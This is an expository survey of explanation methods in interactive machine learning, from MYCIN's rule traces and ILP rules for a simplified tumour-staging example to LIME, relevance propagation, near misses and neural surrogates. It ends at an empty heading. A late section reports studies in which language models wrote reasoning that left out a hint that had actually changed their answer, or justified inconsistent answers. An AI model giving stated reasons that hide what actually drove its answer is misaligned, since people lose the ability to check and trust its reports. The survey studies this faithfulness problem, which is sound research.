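# Kinds of explanation in interactive machine learning, and how learners and people exchange them

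## Interactive learners, relational data and explanations in both directions

Machine learning means building programs that improve at a task by generalising from data. In most projects, the people who know the subject prepare the data, and an automatic procedure then builds the model without them. In interactive machine learning, those people stay involved by responding to what the model produces, and the model changes as a result. An interactive learner is a system that people update in this way while they use it. Examples include a film service that adapts its recommendations to a viewer's ratings and a diagnostic program that a pathologist corrects during routine work.

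Explainable AI, which developed mostly apart from interactive learning, provides methods for showing people why a model reached a decision. In *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) survey the work that combines the two fields. They find that explainable AI lets people inspect a model but not control it, while most research on interactive learning gives them some control but no explanations. Combining the two allows explanations to pass in both directions. A machine explanation gives a person the learner's reasons for a decision or a summary of its model. A corrective explanation is the person's feedback on those reasons, rather than a bare correction of the answer.

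### What a corrected label leaves out

In the ordinary loop, the model predicts a label for a case, a person confirms or replaces the label, and the training procedure uses it to update the model. In active learning, the best-known version, the learner also selects which unlabelled cases to ask about, typically those on which its prediction is least certain, so that experts spend their limited time on labels that are likely to improve the model.

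In this loop, the person gives the learner only the right answer. Suppose that a hospital trains a classifier to recognise advanced tumours on tissue scans, and that all the advanced cases in its collection come from one clinic, whose scanner prints a watermark in the corner. One model could rely on the tumour and its surroundings, and another on the watermark, and both could label every scan in the collection correctly. A pathologist checking the scans would confirm every answer, which gives no reason to prefer either model. The watermark is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper bearing on the task. Teso and colleagues point out that a model that relies on a shortcut can be highly accurate in training and then do badly on real cases where the shortcut is absent, and that standard evaluation does not easily expose the problem. They list COVID-19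 diagnosis among the applications affected by shortcuts.

More labels can repair a model that relies on a shortcut, but only if they include cases where the shortcut or the proper feature appears without the other, such as an advanced tumour without a watermark. Someone has to suspect the watermark before they can look for those cases. Active learning may also miss them, because a model that relies on a watermark can be entirely confident about every scan that has one.

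The alternative is to show the person the model's reasons and accept corrections to them. An early example is EluciDebug, an email-sorting program by Kulesza and colleagues. It used a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model that combines the evidence each word gives for each category. Users saw which words the model used to separate work messages from personal ones and how important each word was, and they could raise or lower that importance themselves. With labels alone, a user could mark a colleague's message about baseball as personal, but could not directly control whether the model based its conclusion on the word "baseball" or on something else in the message.

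### Relational data and rules

A person can correct a model's reason only if the model can represent the correction. This is easy when the reason is a word count, but harder when it depends on how the parts of a case relate to each other.

A medical example, adapted from Schmid and Finzel (2020), in *Mutual Explanations for Cooperative Decision Making in Medicine*, shows the difficulty. Pathologists use codes such as pT3 to record how far a tumour has grown. Scan A contains a tumour, some muscle and some fat; the tumour touches the fat, and the scan carries the label pT3. Scan B also contains a tumour, muscle and fat, but there the muscle lies between the other two, so that tumour and fat do not touch. Scan B is not pT3. (This is a simplified illustration and not a diagnostic criterion.)

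Most machine learning works on tables, with a row for each case and a column for each feature. A table with columns for tumour, muscle and fat would contain "yes, yes, yes" for both scans. The rows are identical and the labels differ, so no method of any kind could learn the distinction from that table. Relational data keep what the table drops. They list the objects in each case and the relations that hold among them:

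```
Scan A                         Scan B
contains_tissue(scan_a,t1).    contains_tissue(scan_b,t2).
contains_tissue(scan_a,m1).    contains_tissue(scan_b,m2).
contains_tissue(scan_a,f1).    contains_tissue(scan_b,f2).
is_tumor(t1).                  is_tumor(t2).
is_muscle(m1).                 is_muscle(m2).
is_fat(f1).                    is_fat(f2).
touches(t1,m1).                touches(t2,m2).
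touches(m1,f1).                touches(m2,f2).
touches(t1,f1).
```

The last line on the left is the whole difference between the scans.

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a form of machine learning that works on such facts. Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive logic programming at 30*, describe its ingredients. A user supplies positive examples (here Scan A), negative examples (Scan B) and background knowledge, which in this case is the list of facts. The ILP system searches for a set of logical rules that, together with the background knowledge, yields the positive examples and none of the negative ones. For the scans it could find this rule:

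```
pT3(A) :- contains_tissue(A,B), is_tumor(B), touches(B,C), is_fat(C).
```

The sign ":-" means "if" and the commas mean "and". Capital letters are variables, so A stands for any scan, not Scan A in particular. In English, a scan is pT3 if it contains a tissue that is a tumour and touches fat. Each condition to the right of the ":-" is a literal.

The rule needs all four literals to exclude Scan B. Without is_fat(C), the tumour's contact with muscle would be enough to make Scan B pT3. Without is_tumor(B), the muscle's contact with fat would be enough. Without touches(B,C), fat anywhere would be enough. contains_tissue(A,B) ties the tumour to the scan in question; without it, the tumour in Scan A would make every scan pT3. The repeated letters also help exclude Scan B, because they require the tumour and the tissue that touches fat to be the same tissue.

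Progol, an influential ILP system of the 1990s, starts from one positive example and builds the most specific rule that accounts for it. For Scan A, this would be a long rule with nearly every fact in the left-hand column as a condition. Progol then starts a new rule with no conditions, which accepts every scan, and adds conditions from the long rule, using the other examples to guide the choice. Schmid and Finzel built their interactive system on Aleph, a later ILP program that follows the same pattern.

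Adding a column for "tumour touches fat" would fix the table, but somebody would have to know beforehand that this relation matters, and the number of candidate columns grows quickly. With six types of tissue and five relations, there are 180 columns of the form "a tissue of this type stands in this relation to a tissue of that type", and 5,400 for chains of three tissues. Schmid makes the general point in *Inductive Programming as Approach to Comprehensible Machine Learning* that turning relations into features is tedious, produces mostly empty tables and loses information. For example, the table doesn't record which tumour each relation involves, so a scan with two tumours can have a "yes" under both "tumour touches fat" and "tumour touches muscle" when no single tumour touches both.

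Schmid concedes that symbolic methods such as ILP are brittle, cope badly with noisy data and have trouble expressing complicated numerical boundaries. Cropper and colleagues add that the results depend heavily on the background knowledge, which experts have usually had to write by hand. In the tumour example, a person or program must first turn an image into facts such as touches(t1,f1), and any error in those facts will carry over into the rule. ILP is still attractive for interactive use because it can often learn from very few examples, sometimes one, and a busy expert will not provide thousands of corrections.

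People can interact with a relational learner without exchanging explanations. In *Toward Interactive Relational Learning*, Rossi and Zhou (2016) proposed a closed loop in which users specify the components and constraints of a relational model, analyse its errors and adjust it. Users must therefore think like model builders, whereas a pathologist is more likely to be able to comment on the reasons for a particular diagnosis.

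### One decision or the whole model

A local explanation covers one decision, while a global explanation covers the whole model. The pT3 rule is global if it is the only rule the learner has. Replacing its variables with actual tissues makes it local: Scan A is pT3 because it contains t1, a tumour that touches f1, which is fat. Teso and colleagues classify rules as global explanations and reserve "local" for explanations that point to influential inputs, training examples or concepts. The division is less strict for a logical learner, because one rule can serve both purposes. In an illustration from *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023), the explanation of a single prediction is the rule that produced it.

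Someone looking for faults can miss them by reading only local explanations. The local explanation for Scan A may be sound even though another rule in the same model accepts other scans because of a watermark. A global explanation would reveal that rule, provided the model is small enough for a person to read.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. A rule learner's model is itself a text that a person can read. A neural network consists of a very large number of numerical weights, and a pathologist learns nothing from reading them, so a separate method has to compute an explanation afterwards. This is often an attribution map, which marks the parts of the input that most influenced one decision. However, a map that highlights the tumour and the fat does not show that the decision depended on the contact between them. An explanation computed afterwards is also separate from the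 model and can disagree with it. An explanation is called "faithful" if it describes what actually drove the decision. A displayed rule is faithful as long as it is the rule the system used, but an attribution map has to be checked for faithfulness.

Some systems are readable only in part. Baskar and colleagues discuss a COVID-19 tool in which neural networks detected clinical features in chest X-rays and a decision tree, a readable series of yes-or-no tests, used those features to reach a conclusion. Its predictions were about as good as those of a single large network. The tool classified one image as "not Covid", and its explanation cited, among other things, a low probability of air-space opacification (cloudy areas in the lung). A senior radiologist objected that the explanation left out an opacity in the right upper lobe that was consistent with Covid. The tree was readable enough for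 the radiologist to find something specific to dispute. But the fault was probably in the network that looked for opacities, and the tree did not show how that network had gone wrong.

### From rule traces to mutual explanations

Experts were using programs' explanations to correct them long before neural networks became common. MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised physicians on infections and antibiotics by applying if-then rules that experts had supplied. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective on the project, its explanations began as a debugging command that displayed the rule behind the current question, written in the programming language LISP. The group then saw that an English version would partly justify the question to a physician. In 1973 Gorry, who had worked at M.I.T. on a program for diagnosing kidney failure, wrote that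 such a program must identify its steps and facts for the expert "so that he can correct one or more of them if necessary".

MYCIN's mature version had two commands for explaining its reasoning, WHY and HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) includes a consultation in which the fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the user types WHY, the program displays the rule it is trying to apply and the conclusion the rule would support about the organism's family. It shows three conditions as already established and the hospital question as still open. A second WHY moves up a level and explains that the family is needed to identify the organism. HOW moves down a level, to the rule or the user's earlier answer that established a given condition.

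TEIRESIAS, a companion program by Randall Davis, used these traces to help experts repair MYCIN's rules. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) reproduces a session in which MYCIN has listed *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas* as likely causes of an infection. The expert objects that *Pseudomonas* is wrong and that *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* are missing. TEIRESIAS displays the rule that led to *Pseudomonas*, which requires that the organism's family be unknown. The expert replies that the family should have been known, so TEIRESIAS displays the two rules that might have established it and marks the condition on which each failed. The expert considers both rules correct but neither applicable to this patient, so a rule must be missing, and he types one in. Once the program's reading of his English has been corrected, MYCIN reruns the case. With the new rule, it no longer lists *Pseudomonas*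 and includes both missing organisms.

Davis had planted the fault by deleting an existing rule, and the session log lists him as the author of the replacement. The session therefore demonstrates a mechanism but does not show how practising physicians would have managed. Unlike an interactive learner, TEIRESIAS did not derive medical rules from cases, so the expert had to formulate the new rule himself. Its lasting contribution is narrowing the expert's task. A physician who would struggle to state everything a program should know about infections can much more easily say what is missing from one faulty chain of reasoning.

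However, being able to read a rule did not guarantee understanding it. MYCIN's rules left out the medical links that would explain why a conclusion followed from its conditions, which was a serious defect for students, who did not already know the rules. Old rules that seemed to make little sense sometimes astonished even the project's own experts, so Davis had TEIRESIAS prompt for a written justification of every new rule.

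Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, defined successful machine learning partly by whether people understand the result. Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, listed intelligibility to the user as an aim, along with more accurate or cheaper information. In 1988 he distinguished three levels of machine learning. A weak learner makes better predictions as it receives more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form. An ultra-strong learner also teaches its hypothesis to people, who then perform better than people who have studied only the training data. Even a highly accurate classifier is a weak learner in this sense if it explains nothing. In the tumour example, printing the pT3 rule makes the system strong. It is ultra-strong only if trainees who have read the rule classify new scans better than trainees who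 have seen only the labelled scans.

To say that a system reaches the highest level is thus to make a claim about people that an experiment can refute. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) stresses this and describes the first experimental demonstration of that level, published in 2018. Participants could not reliably work out a relational concept from examples, but they could apply the definition that an ILP system had learned.

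Michie's scale covers only what the machine communicates to the person and, as Baskar and colleagues observe, does not consider whether the machine can use what a person tells it. Ute Schmid, a computer scientist at the University of Bamberg, took up that other direction. *Interactive Learning with Mutual Explanations in Relational Domains* says that explanations usually go only from the AI system to the user, and proposes mutual explanation, in which the learner also takes in corrections of its explanations. Its example is Dare2Del, an ILP-based assistant that helps people clear out digital clutter.

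Schmid and Finzel applied the idea to medical images, using a version of Aleph that gives experts verbal explanations on request. Suppose this learner has been trained only on Scan A and several scans of healthy tissue. The simplest rule that fits these scans is that a scan is pT3 if it contains a tumour. This rule labels Scan A correctly, so in the ordinary loop the pathologist would confirm the label and move on, and the mistake would surface only when something like Scan B arrived. A pathologist who is shown the rule can accept the label but reject the rule, because the tumour must also touch fat. Schmid and Finzel turn such corrections into constraints on the rules the learner may form next.

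## What each kind of explanation can express and how it is produced

The pathologist in the last example could reject the learner's rule because the system displayed it. Other systems would explain the same decision with a coloured image, a similar case or a paragraph of prose, and the pathologist would learn something different from each. Suppose a model correctly labels Scan A as pT3. The pathologist wants to know whether the model requires the tumour to touch fat or only requires both to be in the scan. The difference matters for Scan B, where muscle separates the tumour from the fat. The entries below are invented examples.

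| Kind of explanation | What the pathologist receives for Scan A | Does it show whether contact matters? |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | The scan with tumour and fat coloured in | No |
| Concept explanation | "Tumour +0.5, fat +0.4, muscle 0" | Only if "tumour–fat contact" is itself a concept |
| Similar training cases | Three earlier scans with the label pT3 | Only if the pathologist works it out by comparing them |
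| Verbalised rule | "Scan A is pT3 because it contains a tumour that touches fat" | Yes |
| Near miss | Scan B, with the note "not pT3, because the tumour is separate from the fat" | Yes |
| Language model's free text | "The tumour has grown as far as the fat" | The wording does, but the model may have decided on other grounds |

### Maps, concepts and similar cases

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) produces an attribution map by experiment, without access to the inside of the model. Rabold, Deininger and colleagues (2019), in *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts*, describe how it works on images. LIME divides the image into patches and makes many altered copies, greying out a random selection of patches in each. It runs the classifier on every copy. Then it looks for a simple weighted sum, g, that predicts the classifier's score, f, from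 the list of patches still visible. It chooses the weights that make this total as small as possible:

```
Σ  π(z) · ( f(z) − g(z') )²
```

Here z is an altered copy of the image, z' lists whether each patch in the copy is visible (1) or hidden (0), and π(z) is a factor that depends on how far the copy is from the original. LIME highlights the patches with the largest weights.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses the inside of the network instead. It starts from the output score and passes it back layer by layer, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution. If a neuron with a relevance of 0.8 received a signal of 3 from one neuron and 1 from another, LRP hands back 0.6 and 0.2. Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, give the general rule, in which a is a neuron's activation and w the weight of a connection:

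```
R_i = Σ_j ( a_i·w_ij / Σ_k a_k·w_kj ) · R_j
```

The shares in each layer add up to the same total, so the pixels' relevance values sum to the network's score. Pixels that counted against the label receive negative relevance.

A single map merges everything that mattered at one spot, such as the colour, texture and shape of a tissue. Concept relevance propagation, an extension of LRP, separates them. It assumes that each filter in the network, a detector for one visual pattern, stands for one concept. It repeats the backward pass with all but one filter in a layer set to zero, which gives a map for that filter alone and a number for its contribution. A person then names the filter after what the images in which it contributed most have in common. That person can be wrong, and a filter named "fat" might respond to any pale area. Even with correct names, the result is only a list of concepts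 and their contributions. It can include a relation such as contact between tumour and fat only if some filter responds to that contact.

A system can also justify a decision by pointing to the training examples relevant to it, which Teso and colleagues call example attributions. It can find these by looking for the cases that the network represents most similarly, or by estimating how the prediction would have changed if a case had been missing from the training data. Examples convey the look of a tissue well because they need no vocabulary, but they don't show which similarity mattered. Three earlier pT3 scans may resemble Scan A because tumour touches fat in all of them, because all of them contain fat, or because they all came from the clinic with the watermark.

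### Two rules, one map

The claim that a map cannot show whether contact matters can be made exact. Take these two rules:

```
% presence rule
pT3(A) :- contains_tissue(A,B), is_tumor(B), contains_tissue(A,C), is_fat(C).

% contact rule
pT3(A) :- contains_tissue(A,B), is_tumor(B), touches(B,C), is_fat(C).
```

Suppose LIME divides Scan A into three patches: tumour, muscle and fat. There are eight ways of hiding some, all or none of them. Under the presence rule, the score is 1 if tumour and fat are both visible and 0 otherwise. The contact rule gives exactly the same eight scores, since hiding either tissue also removes the contact between them, and hiding the muscle changes nothing. LIME therefore receives identical data from the two models and must produce identical maps. If it counts all eight copies equally, the best weighted sum is

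```
g = 0.5·tumour + 0·muscle + 0.5·fat − 0.25
```

The map highlights tumour and fat equally and leaves the muscle blank, whichever rule the model follows, even though only the presence rule labels Scan B as pT3. The pathologist cannot tell from the map which rule the model follows, because the difference between the rules is not part of the calculation that produces the map.

This argument applies to a single map of a single case. Seeing the model's decision on Scan B as well would settle the question for the pathologist, but that information would come from the label, not the map. A finer map might mark only the strip where the tissues meet, which would be a useful hint but would also be consistent with a model that had learned to recognise the strip's colour.

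Besides relations, Rabold, Deininger and colleagues list absence and feature values as hard to show in a map, and Schmid (2021), in *Reconciling Knowledge-Based and Data-Driven AI for Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning*, adds quantity and recursion. Several of Schmid's examples involve inspecting metal parts for hairline cracks and blowholes (small gas pockets). A map that marks a crack fits both "there is a crack" and "there is a crack and no blowhole", although the two rules give different results for a part with both defects. A map cannot mark the absence of a blowhole, though LRP can mark something visible that counted against a label.

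A map doesn't show feature values. In facial expression recognition, it can mark an eye, but not whether the eye was wide open or the lid was tight, which is what mattered. A map also leaves quantity ambiguous. If it marks three blowholes, each smaller than a millimetre, the explanation could be "some blowhole is that small", "at least three are" or "all of them are". A part with two small blowholes and one large one satisfies only "some".

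Recursion allows a rule to refer to itself, so that it covers structures of any size. This definition describes a row of stones in which each is larger than the one before:

```
growing([_]).
growing([X,Y|Rest]) :- smaller(X,Y), growing([Y|Rest]).
```

A row of one stone counts as growing. A longer row counts if its first stone is smaller than its second and the row starting at the second stone is also growing. A map of a three-stone row can mark the three stones but cannot show whether the model would accept a row of ten.

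### From a proof to a sentence

A logical learner classifies a case by proving that it belongs to the class, and a program can turn that proof into sentences. To decide whether Scan A is pT3, Prolog, the programming language in which these rules are written, matches the request with the left side of the contact rule and replaces the variable A with scan_a. It then works through the conditions in order:

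1. For contains_tissue(scan_a,B), it finds t1.
2. It confirms is_tumor(t1).
3. For touches(t1,C), it first finds m1. But m1 is muscle, so is_fat(m1) fails and Prolog goes back.
4. The next tissue that t1 touches is f1. It confirms is_fat(f1), and the proof is complete.

Finzel, Tafler and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation as a process*, store the successful steps of such a proof in what they call an explanatory tree. The attempt with m1 leaves no trace. The conclusion is at the top, the conditions that prove it are directly below, and any condition that itself needed proof has its own branches. In Schmid's version of the tumour example, the system works out contact from the outlines of the tissues, so the tree has a third layer:

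```
pT3(scan_a)
    contains_tissue(scan_a,t1)
    is_tumor(t1)
    touches(t1,f1)
        the outlines of t1 and f1 share at least one point
        the interiors of t1 and f1 do not overlap
    is_fat(f1)
```

Templates turn the classifier's steps into English. When a condition has two arguments, the program puts a reworded version of the predicate between them, so touches(t1,f1) becomes "t1 touches f1". It joins neighbouring conditions with "and" and places "because" between a conclusion and the conditions below it. The result is "Scan A is pT3 because Scan A contains t1 and t1 is a tumour and t1 touches f1 and f1 is fat". The sentence is stilted, but every part corresponds to a step the classifier took.

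The tree also lets a user move between levels of detail. Finzel, Tafler and colleagues show this with a small model of which living things track down which others. A user who asks what "tracks down" means gets a global explanation: one thing tracks down another if the first is a carnivore and the second a herbivore, or if the first is a herbivore and the second a plant. A user who asks about a particular pair gets a local explanation, such as "Bella tracks down Bobby, because Bella is a carnivore and Bobby is a herbivore". The user can then ask for the reason behind either part and continue down the tree to a plain fact, such as that Bobby is a rabbit. A plain fact has no further proof, so the program can show a picture instead. The user can also go back up. For Scan A, the pathologist could go from "t1 touches f1" to the definition of touching, which would reveal any difference between the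 program's meaning of the word and the medical one. From "t1 is a tumour", the next step would be an image of t1.

The demonstration shows that the mechanism works but not that it helps users, because Finzel, Tafler and colleagues left user tests for later. The tree also comes from a successful proof, so it can't explain why the model rejects a case. A pathologist who asks why Scan B is *not* pT3 needs to know which condition failed and what would have had to be different.

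### Near misses

A near miss is a case that differs only slightly from a member of a class but does not belong to it. Patrick Winston introduced the idea in 1970 as a way to teach concepts such as "arch" to programs. Two pillars with a roof on top form an arch. If the pillars touch, so that nothing can pass between them, the structure is a near miss, and it shows the learner that the gap matters. A plain tower of blocks is not an arch either, but it differs in so many ways that the learner cannot tell which difference matters.

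Rabold, Siebers and Schmid (2021), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming*, reverse the roles, so that the program picks near misses to explain a learned rule to a person. Their algorithm, GENME, rests on a formal definition. Let T be the background knowledge together with the learned rules, and let R be the rule that explains a decision. The list θ contains the replacements that turn R into an explanation of one case. For Scan A it is {A → scan_a, B → t1, C → f1}. Now let R' be a minimally changed version of R, and let θ' be another list of replacements. R'θ', the changed rule with these replacements made, is a near-miss explanation if

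```
T ⊨ body(R'θ')   and   T ⊭ head(R'θ')
```

The sign ⊨ means "logically implies". In words, everything on the right side of the changed rule is true of the new case, but the model does not put that case in the class.

To explain Scan A, GENME first collects the known scans that the model does not label as pT3, which here means Scan B. It then swaps a relation in the rule for its opposite, using a list of opposites that the user supplies. Suppose that the list pairs touches with separate_from, and that the background knowledge records separate_from(t2,f2) for Scan B. GENME searches for replacements that make the changed conditions true of Scan B and finds these:

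```
pT3(scan_b) :- contains_tissue(scan_b,t2), is_tumor(t2),
               separate_from(t2,f2), is_fat(f2).
```

The right side is true and the left side is false. In words, Scan B is not pT3, because it contains a tumour but the tumour is separate from the fat.

The choice of opposites needs care. With a bare "does not touch", GENME could pair the tumour in Scan B with the fat in Scan A, since the two do not touch. It would try this absurd explanation before a sensible one, because it starts with the lists that have the fewest changed replacements, and this one keeps f1. The relation separate_from avoids the problem only if it is limited to tissues in the same scan.

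The "degree" of a near miss is the number of replacements that change, and a lower degree means a closer near miss. In a family tree where Ian is Kate's grandfather, 8 of 96 candidate pairs qualify as near misses. The closest has degree 1 and pairs Kate with her grandmother Jodie, which draws attention to the condition that a grandfather is male. In a test on computer files that a user might delete, 68 of 80 candidates qualified, but only one had degree 1. The definition therefore admits many candidates, and selection depends mostly on the ranking. The ranking depends on how someone has named the parts. Scan B has its own names for its tissues, so all three replacements change and the degree is 3. Every other qualifying scan would also have degree 3, so the ranking could not separate them. The arch example avoids this problem by using the same block names in every structure and adding the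 structure to each relation. If the scans were encoded that way, Scan B would have degree 1.

GENME only picks from existing cases, so a hospital without a scan like B could not show one. It is also slow, because a rule with three variables and a family of ten people can require 999 alternative lists for a single candidate. Rabold, Siebers and Schmid acknowledge that checking every candidate is infeasible when there are many objects.

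A near miss is short because it answers a narrower question than a full explanation does. In an example that *Comprehension, Correction and Competence* (Schmid, 2024) takes from Tim Miller's work on explanation, having six legs is enough to explain why a picture shows a beetle *instead of a spider*, although it does not make an animal a beetle. The answer need not mention eyes, wings or stingers. Being short, a near miss also leaves things out. Scan B shows that contact with fat matters, but another near miss would be needed to show that the tissue in contact must be a tumour. The pathologist would learn even less from the two images without the changed rule, because real scans differ in many ways at once.

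### What a rule needs

Unlike a map, a rule needs a named predicate for every condition. If nobody has supplied *touches*, the learner cannot express the contact rule and may build a clumsy substitute from the predicates it has. *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information* (Srinivasan, Vig and Bain, 2018) quotes the domain expert Ross King, who had often seen learned hypotheses that mixed "apples and oranges". He suspected that some of them stood in for something the system had no suitable predicates to express.

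Some knowledge is hard to express in a rule. Schmid connects this with Polanyi's paradox, the observation that people know a great deal that they cannot inspect or put into words, such as how they recognise a face. A pathologist recognises tumour tissue largely by its look, which the rule reduces to is_tumor(t1). A list of adjectives for texture would add little to the rule, but an enlarged image would add a lot, which is a good reason for putting pictures at the ends of an explanatory tree.

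ILP has trouble with noisy data and gradual boundaries. *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reviews variants developed to reduce these problems. Some attach probabilities to rules, and others combine rules with neural networks. But a rule with a probability is harder to read than a plain one.

Length is a further obstacle. Donald Michie suggested that the human brain can take in explanations only up to a certain complexity, even when they are in readable form. The contact rule has four conditions and is easy to grasp, whereas a model with forty rules of ten conditions each is readable only in principle. Srinivasan and colleagues shorten explanations by inventing intermediate terms. Applied to the contact rule, this gives:

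```
reaches_fat(B) :- touches(B,C), is_fat(C).
pT3(A) :- contains_tissue(A,B), is_tumor(B), reaches_fat(B).
```

The two versions accept exactly the same scans, but the main rule is now shorter, and a user can look up reaches_fat when necessary.

These objections limit where rules are useful, but someone can address them by adding a missing predicate or splitting up a long rule. Hiding the same three patches in more combinations will never make the map distinguish presence from contact.

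### Fitting rules to a neural network

Researchers have tried to explain neural networks with rules because networks are good at recognising tissue from its appearance, while rules are well suited to describing how tissues are arranged. The usual method is to train a surrogate, a readable model that imitates the network. The surrogate's positive examples are the cases that the network assigns to the class, correctly or not.

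LIME-Aleph, the method of Rabold, Deininger and colleagues, builds a surrogate for a single image. It uses LIME to find the most important patches, then records their colours and spatial relations. It then swaps the positions of two related patches, rather than hiding patches, and runs the network on the new image. The new arrangement becomes a positive example if the network's score stays above a threshold, and a negative one otherwise. Aleph, the ILP program, learns a rule from these examples. Swapping patches provides information that hiding them could not. If the fat in Scan A changed places with a patch of background far from the tumour, a model that uses the presence rule would still output pT3, while one that uses the contact rule would not.

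Rabold, Deininger and colleagues tested the method on artificial images of coloured squares. One network had learned to recognise a green square to the left of a blue one, and Aleph recovered exactly that rule from three positive and four negative arrangements. Another network had learned to recognise towers, which had a blue square at the bottom and a green and a cyan square stacked directly on it in either order. Aleph found only that cyan must be on top of some other square, a rule that fitted 9 of the 11 arrangements. Given one more patch, it found that cyan must be above blue. Both rules are true of the tower being explained, but they also fit a cyan square on a blue one with the green square off to the side. The method also relied on a regular grid of equal squares, and the irregular outlines of real tissue would be much harder to swap.

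CoReX, from Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, covers a whole set of images. It extracts concepts from the network's last convolutional layer with concept relevance propagation and keeps those with high relevance. It then draws an outline around each concept and computes how the outlines lie relative to one another. Aleph learns rules from the resulting facts. For a network that distinguishes teapots from vases, one illustrative rule is:

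```
is_class(A) :- right_of(A, pos(A,spout), pos(A,handle)).
```

Under one rule, an image shows a teapot if the spout is to the right of the handle and both parts count in favour of the label. The rule fails for teapots that face the other way, so the full model needs more rules.

The standard check on a surrogate is fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same answer as the network. CoReX reached between 0.986 and 1.0 on images of faces, household objects and colon tissue, but these figures are less impressive than they look. The rules for the training and test images contain different numbers of concepts, so Finzel, Hilme and colleagues seem to have fitted rules to each set separately and measured agreement on the images used for fitting. Aleph also adds to the model, as an exception, any positive example that no rule covers, which can raise fidelity without explaining anything.

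Agreement between two models' answers would not be enough, because the models can reach the same answers for different reasons. Finzel, Hilme and colleagues therefore also switched off filters in the networks. They first switched off those whose relevance was too low to enter the background knowledge and measured performance. They then also switched off the filters that appear in the rules and measured it again. If the network depends on the concepts in the rules, performance should fall at the second step. They report F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

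| Images | Fidelity of the rules | F1 without low-relevance filters | F1 without the rules' filters as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces with features in place or shuffled (training) | 0.986 | 0.992 | 0.299 |
| Faces with features in place or shuffled (test) | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.669 |
| Teapots and vases (training) | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Healthy and cancerous colon tissue (test) | 0.998 | 0.937 | 0.937 |

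For the faces, the network clearly depends on the concepts in the rules. For the teapots and the tissue, the rules match the network's outputs almost perfectly, yet the network performs just as well without the concepts in them, probably because other filters carry the same information. In those cases, the rules describe a pattern in the network's outputs but may not describe how it produces them. It would help to test the effect of switching off an equal number of relevant filters that the rules do not mention.

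Srinivasan and colleagues avoid part of the translation problem by giving the network logical features from the start. The inputs of their deep relational machines are statements that are true or false of a case, such as that a molecule contains a seven-membered ring connected to a lactone ring. To explain a prediction, the method searches the statements that are true of the case for the combination that best reproduces the network's predictions for similar cases. Fidelity is local, meaning that it is measured on these similar cases. If the network gives ten of them the same label as the case being explained and ten a different label, and the explanation reproduces nine of the first group and seven of the second, its fidelity is 16/20, or 0.8. Several combinations often tie, and the method then chooses the one whose predicates an expert has rated as more relevant.

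A local explanation makes a smaller claim than a surrogate for the whole network, but a surrogate that copies a large network exactly may be as hard to understand as the network, and a simple one will be wrong in places. Shared features, like the columns of a table, can still fail to record which object has which property. For example, they may record that a toy train has a short car and a closed car, but not whether any one car is both.

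### Reasons in a language model's own words

A language model can explain a decision in any terms that language allows. It can mention contact, absence and quantity, describe a texture, and adjust its wording to the reader. However, it produces the explanation in the same way as the answer, by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, so the explanation may not give the real reason for the answer. A program that fills in a template from a proof derives the sentence "Scan A is pT3 because its tumour touches fat" from the steps of the decision. A language model may write the same sentence because such sentences usually accompany such diagnoses, even if a watermark on the scan determined its answer.

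Researchers test whether a model's stated reasons are faithful by changing something that should not affect its answer and checking whether the reasons mention the change. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer. They selected the cases in which the hint changed the model's choice and read the reasoning the model wrote before answering. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The reasoning tended to be longer when it left out the hint, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

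Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without planted hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked comparison questions in both directions, such as whether one thing is larger than another and then the reverse, and looked for models that systematically gave the same answer to both while writing a plausible justification each time. GPT-4o mini did this for 13% of the question pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning for 0.04%. A model may rarely contradict itself on ordinary questions and still fail to mention a planted influence such as the watermark, which is why the same Claude model can look unreliable in one study and nearly flawless in the other. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages should not be applied to current ones.

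The pathologist can run the same kind of test without access to the model's internals. If removing the watermark from Scan A changes the diagnosis, an explanation that didn't mention the watermark was unfaithful, even if it described the tumour well. If the diagnosis stays the same, the test rules out only the watermark, and someone still has to think of what to change next.

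## Choosing an explanation for a given user and task

An attribution map of Scan A cannot show whether the model requires the tumour to touch the fat, but it can show at a glance that the model relied on the watermark in the corner. A rule or a near miss therefore suits someone who asks about contact, and a map suits someone who suspects the watermark. The conclusions that a person can properly draw from an explanation make up its scope. A designer can use scope to choose a format in four steps:

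1. Name the user, for example a developer, a domain expert, a student or a person affected by the decision.
2. Write down the question this user must answer, precisely enough for it to have a right answer.
3. List the explanations whose scope covers that question.
4. Give them to people from the user group, have them answer the question, and count the correct answers.

Schmid and Wrede (2022), in *What is Missing in XAI So Far?*, offer some guidance for the first three steps. They associate highlighting with developers, who use it to find models that rely on accidental patterns in the training data. Domain experts use explanations to support decisions and need them to be faithful and expressive. Highlighting also suits situations that need a fast response, while critical decisions, such as medical diagnoses, may need several formats together. Schmid and Wrede also describe Explainability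 Fact Sheets, which record what a method such as LIME can do and how researchers have validated it.

A user group is only a starting point for choosing an explanation, because people in the same group can have different questions and one person's question can change within minutes. Schmid and Wrede point out that personalisation usually relies on preferences users state at the start, which the system does not revise when a user fails to understand something.

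### Three people and one scan

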